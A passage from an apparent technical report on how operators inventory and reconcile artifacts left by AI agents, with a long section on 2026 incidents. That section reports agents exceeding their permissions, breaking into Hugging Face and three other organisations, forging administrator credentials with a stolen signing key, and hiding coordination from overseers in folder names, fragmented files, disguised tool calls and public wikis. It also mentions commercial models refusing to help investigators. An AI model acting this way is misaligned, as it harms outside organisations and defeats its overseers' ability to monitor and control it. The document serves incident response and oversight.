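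A hash alone may not hide the content. If an entry contains the hash of an employee's email address, someone with a staff list can hash each address and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a random value before hashing, storing that value with the content, and deleting both together.

Removing too much from the records can leave the operator unable to find an artifact. *halo-record* replaces the arguments of tool calls with hashes and a summary from which it tries to remove secrets and personal data. It finds these by matching common formats, so it may miss unusual ones. If only a hash of the identifier of the virtual machine (6) survived, the operator could check whether a particular machine matched but couldn't use the hash to look the machine up. An inventory therefore needs readable resource identifiers but rarely the full prompt, so it conflicts less with privacy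 than logs that have to explain why an agent acted.

### When an artifact outlives its log

The table below compares the assumed lifetimes of four load-test artifacts with four retention periods. Each figure is the number of days the artifact would exist without the log entry for its creation, counting six months as 183 days.

| Artifact | Assumed lifetime | 30-day log | 90-day log | Six-month log | 400-day log |
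|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (6) | 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access key (8) | 365 days | 335 | 275 | 182 | 0 |
| Scheduled job (9) | 730 days | 700 | 640 | 547 | 330 |
| Comment (11) | 1,825 days | 1,795 | 1,735 | 1,642 | 1,425 |

Suppose the cloud log keeps entries for 90 days and somebody misuses the access key on day 300. A new log entry identifies the key, but the entry connecting the key to `run-0412` expired seven months earlier. The operator can disable the key but may not realise that it should also examine the run's other artifacts.

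Even a log that lasts as long as the artifact may be too short, because people need time to notice a problem. If T is the artifact's lifetime and d is the longest expected delay in noticing, the retention period R should satisfy

R ≥ T + d

With a delay of 90 days, the entry for the access key has to last 455 days, longer than any default in the earlier table. The operator can't calculate R for the comment in advance because nobody knows how long it will stay online.

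Before a log expires, the operator can copy the creation entry for each surviving artifact into the inventory, along with an inclusion proof. As long as the witness keeps the matching root, an auditor can verify the copied entry after the rest of the log is gone. This is better than keeping every log forever, which would be expensive and hard to justify under privacy law. For the load test, the operator would keep perhaps a dozen entries instead of thousands. But the operator can copy entries only for artifacts it already knows about. If someone finds the paste (12) two years later, the network log that could have connected it to the run will probably no longer exist.

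## Searching after the fact: what the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that some of their agents had acted outside their tasks, in several cases on other organisations' systems. Both companies had to reconstruct events from whatever records remained. These cases test whether an operator can inventory its agents' artifacts afterwards without having prepared to do so.

Published accounts of the incidents mostly count actions and accesses. An action is anything an agent did or tried to do, and an access means it entered a system or read data. Either can happen without leaving an artifact. The table separates actions, accesses and artifacts in the largest case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

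| Figure | What it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 | Agents' actions that Hugging Face recovered | Actions |
| 41 | Hugging Face server processes in which agents ran code | Accesses |
| 4 | Private code repositories that agents downloaded | Accesses |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on the agents' main message board | Artifacts |
| 22 | Administrator accounts that agents created and OpenAI removed | Artifacts |

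The first figure comes from the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The message count comes from METR and the other three from OpenAI's technical report. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's comments in Fortune (2026), so the figure gives little idea of how many artifacts remained. The types can also overlap. Downloading a repository is an access that also creates an artifact, the copy, wherever the agent stored it.

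### Notes on a shared package server

OpenAI tests its agents in containers meant to isolate them from each other and, in many tests, from the internet. It gave the agents access to an internal package server, Artifactory, so that they could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent wrote the first known file there on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, others found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

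OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a common pattern in which one agent leaves a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents notice it and realise they can communicate there too. A note that looks harmless when written can therefore change what later runs do, much like the new line in the load test's instruction file (3).

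As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts, people at OpenAI saw some of this activity early. With the discoveries of July, the sequence was:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
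- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found an unauthorised account, repositories, plugins and configuration changes.

The last of these discoveries came 76 days after the first known file, and the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. As a side effect, the notes disappeared from the working server before those leaders knew that agents were using them to communicate.

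The agents shared one credential for the server, so investigators had to use the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, to work out which run had written a note.

### Seventy thousand messages or twenty million files

OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, including ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software. The next day, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks set up a new message board on the rebuilt server and wrote their messages as folder names. An operator who searched only file contents would have missed these messages, because the folders could be empty.

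The size of this message board depends on what counts as one artifact. METR worked from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July:

1. The relevant part of the server held about 20 million files and folders.
2. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with the prefix that agents used for messages.
3. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of larger files, which agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces.
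4. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and estimated that a few thousand more remained unclassified.

The usual figure of 70,000 counts only communications. It leaves out 18.8 million other entries, which METR and an OpenAI researcher examined by sampling. These entries didn't look like deliberate messages, but METR believes that over 90% were related to agents cheating on security tasks. Many appear to be traces that the server saved when agents tried to reach outside addresses. Such traces belong in an inventory because the agents' runs produced them, even though no agent meant to. An operator deciding what to delete would need to count them, but someone studying how the agents cooperated would need only the count of communications.

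### Signing material that later agents used

On 13 July, agents stole the package server's signing key, the secret it uses to prove that login credentials are genuine, and used it to make an administrator credential. Six days later, agents based on a different model found signing material and credential-making code that earlier agents had left on the server, where anyone could read them without logging in. They made a new administrator credential, and the server accepted it.

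Although they were only stored files, these leftovers were more dangerous than most accounts or running programs. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the server, because they could create new credentials at any time. An operator could have deleted every account the agents had created without ending their access. Searching for one model's artifacts would also have been too narrow, because agents based on one model left the files and agents based on another used them.

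A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. In the first hours of 20 July, responders:

- terminated six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created
- disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages

These figures cover what responders removed or disabled, which may differ from what the agents created. Some of the 311 repositories may have existed before the agents used them. OpenAI's timeline also shows that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. The agents may have deleted these themselves, in which case the responders' count would not include them.

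The agents had also created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network and, on 9 July, obtained access tokens valid for a year.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but that Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible.

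Its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had used another organisation's computer as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Its investigators matched the logged commands with records from their own platform. They also deciphered most of the encrypted material using an open-weight language model, which they could run on their own computers. Commercial models had refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face said that AI analysis reduced days of work to hours.

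The total is a lower bound, since Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs. It also leaves out everything before 9 July. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository, requested a new private dataset and published two small applications that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking these to the July intrusion. An inventory of what OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face would still need to include them, even though an investigation of the intrusion could reasonably omit them. OpenAI described them publicly on 26 August, three months after the agents created them.

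During the July intrusion, the agents left several kinds of artifact on Hugging Face's systems:

- datasets that they used to exchange commands and results
- pods with extensive permissions
- a change to a private code repository and a draft pull request
- an outside computer that they had registered on the company's private network

Hugging Face could find these more easily than OpenAI could, because it controlled the systems and their logs. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The draft pull request is now closed, its branch is deleted, and none of the code reached production.

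### How the two companies connected their investigations

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. The security alert two days later initially showed no connection to Hugging Face.

Three matches on 20 July linked the cases:

1. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack.
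2. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence.
3. The same outside account appeared in both investigations.

Any one match might have another explanation, but all three together would be hard to explain without a shared cause. The first match was possible only because OpenAI had kept the files in the outside account instead of deleting them immediately.

The matches identified OpenAI as the operator nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Connecting artifacts to runs took longer and required the transcripts. The search for affected services also continued, and in late July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had accessed four more accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). That figure counts accesses rather than artifacts. OpenAI's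 technical report describes one of the accounts as a store for credentials, data and attack files, so that single access led to many artifacts.

The agents had also sent results through public paste sites. OpenAI learned this by investigating the computer the agents were using as a base. As with the load test's paste (12), somebody would still have to find the pages.

### How much METR could check

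Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises in late July and August. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of it. The period excluded the first notes in May and the reuse of signing material on 19 July.

They had the copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's location and message prefix, so an agent that used only other channels could be missing.

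To check coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that:

- agents in the transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages
- the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the message board, partly because container resets had caused gaps

These are unusually good results for attribution. The investigators could usually find the run that wrote a given message, even though the runs shared a credential. But METR drew its sample from messages it had already found, so the check couldn't measure how many artifacts existed elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server. METR found this plausible but didn't investigate it closely. The estimate doesn't cover the files that agents exchanged through outside services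 and Hugging Face datasets.

The records had other weaknesses. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately disguised, although every example METR found was a small experiment. OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access, so the agents might have altered the board first. METR considered this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, because many transcripts contained millions of tokens. One of these agents initially missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. An operator who delegates a search to AI should therefore test the search on artifacts whose locations are already known.

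### The German wiki

DseWiki, an old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, received nearly 17,000 edits from AI agents in spring 2026. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had received about 20 in the previous decade.

Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. They were apparently working on web research tasks with a time limit, and left answers for each other. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the pages as spam. Activity increased sharply from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. Some agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies of pages. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

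The moderator found the artifacts within nine days but had no obvious way to know whose they were. About three quarters of the agents' edits came after that. The moderator had been removing the agents' pages since June, but nobody identified the agents until late August. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports instead that nobody noticed the activity itself until late August.

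Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues made the connection in late August, while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They had asked a language model to list types of website software that an agent might be able to post to, then searched sites that used them. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September.

The wiki's edit history was a much better source than its current pages because it preserved the names agents had used and earlier versions of the text, which let the researchers study material that was no longer visible. Public server logs added network addresses. The researchers still acknowledged gaps in their data, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

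Published totals range from more than 15,000 edits to 18,000 messages, partly because the accounts count different things. None of these totals is the number of artifacts that remain, since twenty edits may have produced a single page that a moderator later deleted. The agents used 3,700 different names, but this isn't a count of agents or runs, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

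### How strong the evidence against OpenAI was

Before OpenAI responded, the researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents were its own. They differ in strength:

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI | OpenAI's agents wrote the edits | Anyone can choose a name |
| Agents shared answers to timed tasks | Somebody was training or testing agents | Other companies do this too |
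| About 98.5% of edits came from Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI, which often uses that cloud | Microsoft has many other customers |
| Activity stopped after visits linked to OpenAI | OpenAI may have found and stopped the agents | The timing may be a coincidence |

Fortune (2026) reported the details about account names and visits, and ICTbusiness reported the share of edits from Microsoft's cloud. A prankster could have chosen the names, and another company's model might name OpenAI after training on text from OpenAI's models. But a prankster would have needed a reason to make thousands of edits to a wiki that almost nobody read, and many of the posts made sense only as help for other agents with the same tasks.

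The network addresses are better evidence, though the large number of edits can make them seem stronger than they are. Suppose that nearly all edits by OpenAI's agents would come from Microsoft's cloud, and that one in five other possible operators would also have used it. The addresses would then make the case for OpenAI five times as strong relative to the alternatives:

P(Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI) / P(Microsoft's cloud | another operator) ≈ 1 / 0.2 = 5

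If OpenAI and the alternatives had seemed equally likely beforehand, the factor of five would raise the probability that OpenAI was responsible from 50% to 83%. Applying it again for each of 17,000 edits would be a mistake, because one operator running thousands of agents would probably use the same cloud for all of them.

The combined evidence made it almost certain that automated agents had written the edits and likely that the agents were OpenAI's, but it couldn't show which runs were involved. Reuters also had two unnamed sources who supported the attribution. OpenAI then acknowledged the activity, but its spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and wouldn't have belonged in a report about that incident.

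According to the Reuters report that Willison quotes, OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier. Four sources told Reuters that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Outsiders therefore can't assume that an operator's public list includes everything the operator has found.

### Searching for more sites

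Within hours of the wiki's data being published, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September.

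*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the finds. A wiki for a school chemistry class had close to 30 agent edits, and text-sharing sites had more than 100 messages. The original researchers added ten sites to their own report. The groups' lists may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some sites twice.

Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers usually couldn't tell which company's agents had written the posts. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

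A search for known names and phrases is likely to find agents that behave like the ones already discovered. It would probably miss an agent that posted a single answer under an ordinary name. False matches became more likely after the agents' messages were published on 4 September, because anyone could then read and imitate them. A post reliably dated before publication is therefore stronger evidence than a similar one from the following week.

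### OpenAI's wider review

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes the notifications as part of a broad review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 petabytes of data were under review.

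One computer reading a gigabyte per second would need about 19 months to read that much data, but a thousand computers could do it in 14 hours. Deciding which activity was unauthorised, and whether it left any artifacts, is probably harder than reading the data. The number of organisations is a poor guide to the number of artifacts, because a single notification could concern one unwanted request or thousands of posts.

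How OpenAI classified an incident also affected how soon outsiders learned of it. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It regarded the wiki edits as another example of misalignment, meaning its models had behaved in ways it didn't intend. OpenAI said neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases. This distinction shouldn't matter for an inventory, because an unwanted post remains on a website however the operator classifies it.

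Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. In one of the Australian cases, an agent accessed the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the case was public on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. To find out whether the agent left anything there, the portal's owner would have to check for new accounts, submitted forms and changed records, ideally using the exact times from OpenAI's logs.

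### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network*, Anthropic discovered the intrusions only when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. It could search the sessions because it had kept the records, but nothing had alerted it when the intrusions happened.

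Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. In one case, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The package is one artifact, but it may have left others on each of those systems. Anthropic's session records might show that the model published the package, but evidence of what the package did on a stranger's computer would mostly be on that computer.

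The UK AI Security Institute detected a problem much closer to the time it happened. Its case covered 122 test runs with OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's account of tests by outside organisations, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. That hour doesn't include the time between the agents' first unauthorised action and the alert.

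One artifact in that case was a server that published attack files on the internet. It didn't work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it. That makes harm less likely, but the server still belonged in an inventory until somebody removed it.

A day later, another testing partner, Irregular, told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests. In both cases OpenAI supplied the model and the testing organisation was the operator. It had the first opportunity to notice the problem, and OpenAI depended on it for the information.

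### How the cases compare

In the table, the delay runs from the first known artifact or access until somebody found it, unless the entry states otherwise.

| Case | Who found it | Delay | How complete the list is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server before the rebuild | OpenAI staff | About 5 weeks to the first sighting, 11 to the security response | Partial; the rebuild cleared the message board |
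| Package server after the rebuild | OpenAI, following an alert | 11 days | Good for the main message board, weaker for other channels |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's monitoring | About 2 days; 9 until OpenAI made the connection | Good for Hugging Face's own systems, partial for agents' actions |
| German wiki | A moderator, then outside researchers | 9 days to notice the posts, about 3 months to identify the agents | Good for the surviving edit history, unknown for other sites |
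| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Between 6 and 11 weeks | Access known, artifacts unclear |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in a review of sessions | Up to 4 months | Depends on session records; effects on 15 systems are harder to trace |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's monitoring | Contained roughly an hour after detection | Probably good for its own machines |

The owner of a system often noticed an artifact before the agent's operator did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and the wiki's moderator saw the posts, but neither could identify the operator at first. OpenAI had the transcripts that could connect an artifact to a run, but it didn't know where to look. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence, they made the connection within a day. An operator could make this easier by giving outsiders a contact address and including an identifier in its agents' web requests.

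### Missing cases

The table contains only incidents that somebody found and made public, so it can't show what share of artifacts operators find. The delays are also misleadingly short, because by December 2026 the longest possible delay for an artifact created in May was about seven months. If people found half of the artifacts from May within three months and the other half after two years, a list compiled in December would contain only the first half and show no delay longer than three months.

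Nearly all of these incidents also come from training or testing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and many of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent doing ordinary office work has less reason to look for a way around its restrictions, so it may leave fewer artifacts in unexpected places.

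But ordinary operators may also find it harder to search for what their agents leave. OpenAI had complete or nearly complete transcripts for most of the agents, outside experts and enough computing power to analyse them. A small company may have only a 30-day session log and no record of its agents' reasoning. If its agent posted one text on a public site in May, the text might never be connected with the company, and the case would be missing from comparisons like this one.

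## Reconciling the lists and estimating what is missing

An operator that has kept good records ends up with several partial lists of what a run left behind. The lists overlap, use different names for the same thing and sometimes contradict each other. Reconciliation means merging them into one list and explaining each contradiction. The operator can also use the overlap to estimate how many artifacts are missing from every list, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often don't hold for agents' artifacts.

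### Merging the lists

The operator needs both records of creation and scans of the present state. A creation record, such as the tool log or the control-plane log, shows what the agent or its scripts tried to make. A scan, such as a comparison of the workspace or a listing of the cloud account, shows what exists now. Merging them takes five steps:

1. Collect the records and scans, and note the period or time that each one covers.
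2. Write every entry in the same form, with the artifact's kind, identifier, location, time and source.
3. Match entries that refer to the same artifact, using an identifier that doesn't change.
4. Merge the matching entries into one item, but keep the names of all its sources.
5. Investigate every item that has a creation record but no scan result, or the reverse.

Matching is harder than it looks, because the most readable identifier is often the least stable.

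| Artifact | Identifier to match on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File | Path and hash | A script renames or rewrites the file |
| Commit | Commit identifier and the run's trailer | A squash merge creates a new identifier |
| Virtual machine or disk | The provider's resource identifier | Two machines have the same name |
| Access key | The key's public identifier | One user account holds several keys |
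| Comment | Permanent web address | The site moves the discussion |

If a request for a virtual machine times out and the agent repeats it, the tool log contains two requests, but the provider may have created one machine or two. To find out, the operator has to compare the resource identifiers in the provider's responses. A single log entry, such as `bash setup.sh`, can also correspond to several artifacts, which should stay separate items that share a source.

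### Treating each mismatch as a question

A mismatch can have several explanations, most of them harmless.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but not found | Somebody deleted it, it moved, the request failed, or the scan didn't cover its location | Deletion records, other locations, the service's response, the scan's coverage |
| Found but not recorded | Someone else made it, or the recording has a gap | Creation time, credential, colleagues' work |
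| Recorded and found, but different | Someone changed it later, or the log has the wrong details | Later log entries, the artifact's history |

An unmatched entry could also mean that the agent hid or invented an action, which is what Vispute and Kadam look for, but an operator building an inventory should rule out the ordinary explanations first.

A gap in the recording may have hidden more than one artifact. Suppose the load test's operator lists everything in the cloud account and finds the scheduled job (9), which isn't in the tool log. The control-plane log shows that the run's credential created the job, so the operator looks for the script responsible. If a copy of the script survives, the operator can read it and also find the upload to the paste site (12). An operator who only added the job to the list would miss the paste.

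Some mismatches will remain unexplained. The items involved should stay in the inventory, labeled as unexplained, because removing them would make the inventory look more certain than it is.

### Drift detection as a model

Cloud engineers already reconcile lists in a similar way. With infrastructure as code (IaC), they describe cloud resources in files, and a program creates the resources from those files. If the resources later differ from the files, engineers call the difference drift.

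Amazon's IaC service, CloudFormation, compares the expected properties of each resource with its actual ones. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists four possible results for a resource:

- `IN_SYNC`: the resource matches its description.
- `MODIFIED`: the resource exists but differs from its description.
- `DELETED`: the resource no longer exists.
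- `NOT_CHECKED`: CloudFormation hasn't compared the resource, for example because its type doesn't support drift detection.

The last of these is the most useful for an inventory. The scan of the load test doesn't cover the issue tracker, so the operator should mark the comment (11) as "not checked" rather than "not found", which would suggest that someone had looked.

CloudFormation doesn't preserve this distinction when it summarises a stack (a group of resources). A stack has the status `IN_SYNC` even if none of its resources support drift detection. An inventory with the same rule could report a cloud account as fully reconciled when nobody had checked anything in it.

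Drift detection also compares only properties that somebody set explicitly. If an agent changed a property the engineers had left at its default value, CloudFormation wouldn't report the change. It can also report drift where there is none, for example when the description gives a size as 1024 MB and the service returns 1 GB.

For an inventory, the main weakness of ordinary drift detection is that it covers only resources the IaC program already manages. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Terraform, the most widely used IaC program, can't detect resources that people create through other tools. Agents often use those other tools. Some commercial products look for unmanaged resources by repeatedly scanning the whole account. The cloud has no central record of an account's current state, so a scanner has to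 query each service separately, for every region and resource type, and may exceed the provider's request limits.

Their own system, NSync, starts from the provider's log of requests instead. Console users, scripts and IaC programs all change the cloud by sending requests to the same APIs, so the log records changes from all of them. NSync filters out noise, such as resources that somebody created and then deleted, and uses a language model to infer what change the remaining requests were meant to make. It then updates the IaC files to include that change.

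An operator could filter the load test's control-plane log in the same way, but should expect to find other people's resources too. Engineers told Yang, Guan and colleagues that they bypass IaC to fix emergencies, adjust performance and turn on extra logging while debugging. *RIVA* (2026), which describes a drift detection system built on language models, also lists causes of drift that involve no person or agent, including automatic scaling and provider faults that create resources with wrong settings and no error message.

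### Estimating what none of the lists contains

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating a total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

For lists of artifacts, let a and b be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of items on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is m/b. If the first list contains the same share of all artifacts, then a/N = m/b, and so

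N ≈ ab/m

This formula is unreliable for small numbers and gives no answer if the lists share nothing. The Chapman correction reduces the problem:

N ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers miss. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applies the corrected formula to two databases, lists four assumptions. An agent's run can break all of them:

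| Assumption | How an agent's run can break it |
|---|---|
| The population is closed | A scheduled job keeps creating artifacts between scans |
| Matching is reliable | The lists use different names for one machine |
| The lists are independent | Both lists depend on the agent using an approved tool |
| Every item is equally likely to appear | A file is easier to find than an anonymous post |

Dependence between lists is especially hard to avoid. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that positive dependence, where being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, makes the estimate too low. Negative dependence makes it too high. In French hospitals, the doctors who code a diagnosis often also have to report the case elsewhere, so a case they overlook may be missing from both databases. An agent's cloud tool can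 create the same problem if it both logs the request and adds the run's tag, because a script that bypasses the tool may leave neither a log entry nor a tag.

### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it, treating each inspector's findings as one list. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

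Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested capture-recapture against known defect counts in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Their data came from NASA software professionals' inspections of eight requirements documents, one of which described a cash machine and contained 29 defects. They tried every possible combination of inspectors for each document to compare the estimates from two inspectors with those from three or more.

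The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough to use, and even the best method for three inspectors had a median error above 27%. With four or five, the methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

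Agents' records are probably a worse fit than inspectors' findings. Inspectors all read the same document, but a tool log, a cloud log and a network log each cover a different part of the agent's activity.

### The estimate for the load test

Suppose the operator has the tool log and a scan that keeps only items it can attribute to the run. The scan combines the workspace comparison (1 to 3), marks in the repository (4 and 5) and a tag search (6 to 8).

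- The tool log has seven items: 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11.
- The attributed scan has eight items: 1 to 8.
- Six items are on both lists: 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

Together the lists contain nine artifacts. The basic formula gives 7 × 8 / 6, or about 9.3, and the Chapman correction gives almost the same result. The true total is twelve, but an operator relying on these estimates might conclude that the inventory is essentially complete.

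Adding a margin of error makes the conclusion look more reliable than it is. The usual variance for the Chapman estimate is

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

Here it is about 0.37, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8.1 to 10.5. The interval doesn't include the true total. It accounts for chance in which items each list contains, but not for artifacts that neither method could detect.

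The scheduled job (9), the log store (10) and the paste (12) are in that position. Under the formula, the six shared items imply that both methods find most artifacts, but these are the easy ones, which the agent created by direct command in places the operator controls.

Looking only at the cloud account doesn't help. The account contains five of the run's artifacts, but the tool log has two items there and the scan has three, with two in common. The formula therefore gives a total of three, which suggests that nothing is missing.

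Other pairs of lists from the same run give very different answers. The control-plane log has five items: 6 to 10.

| Lists | Items on each | Items on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log and attributed scan | 7 and 8 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Attributed scan and control-plane log | 8 and 5 | 3 | 13.3 |
| Tool log and control-plane log | 7 and 5 | 2 | 17.5 |

The last estimate is too high because the control-plane log covers only the cloud account, while most of the tool log's items are elsewhere. The two logs therefore overlap little, and a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many artifacts are missing. The middle estimate is fairly close to twelve only by luck.

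A matching error can also improve an estimate by accident. If the operator failed to recognise the virtual machine (6) as the same item in the tool log and the scan, the overlap would fall to five and the estimate would rise to 11.2. That is closer to the truth, but the merged list would contain the same machine twice.

Using three lists together allows for some dependence between them, but requires another assumption. A common one is that the relationship between any two lists is the same for items on the third list as for items that aren't on it. The estimated number of missing items is then

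(only T × only S × only C × all three) / (T and S only × T and C only × S and C only)

where T is the tool log, S is the scan and C is the control-plane log. For the load test this is (1 × 1 × 2 × 2) / (4 × 0 × 1), which has no finite answer because no item is on both logs but missing from the scan. If there were one such item, the formula would estimate that one artifact was missing. A single entry thus decides whether the estimate is small or infinite.

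Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why model fitting can't solve this problem. Any such estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen items relate to the seen ones, and that assumption can't be tested with the data. Two models can fit the observed lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise giving no estimate if no assumption can be justified for the data in question. This advice applies to the load test, where the operator has good reason to think that the missing artifacts differ from the ones it found.

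Adding sources is more productive than improving the formula:

| Source added | New artifacts | Total listed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 | 7 | 58% |
| Attributed scan | 2, 7 | 9 | 75% |
| Control-plane log | 9, 10 | 11 | 92% |
| Network log | 12, as a connection only | 12 | 100% |

The last row is generous. Until somebody finds the page behind the connection, the inventory should list the paste (12) as a lead.

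### Applying the formula to Claude Code commits

The census of public repositories by Khosravani and Mockus is a much larger example. In the October 2025 snapshot, their bot account search found 28,154 Claude Code commits and their signature search found 843,795. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common.

The following arithmetic isn't theirs:

28,154 × 843,795 / 21,971 ≈ 1.08 million

The signature search found 850,157 Claude Code commits. Of the bot account's commits, 78% also had a signature, so the search may have found 78% of all Claude Code commits and missed about 231,000.

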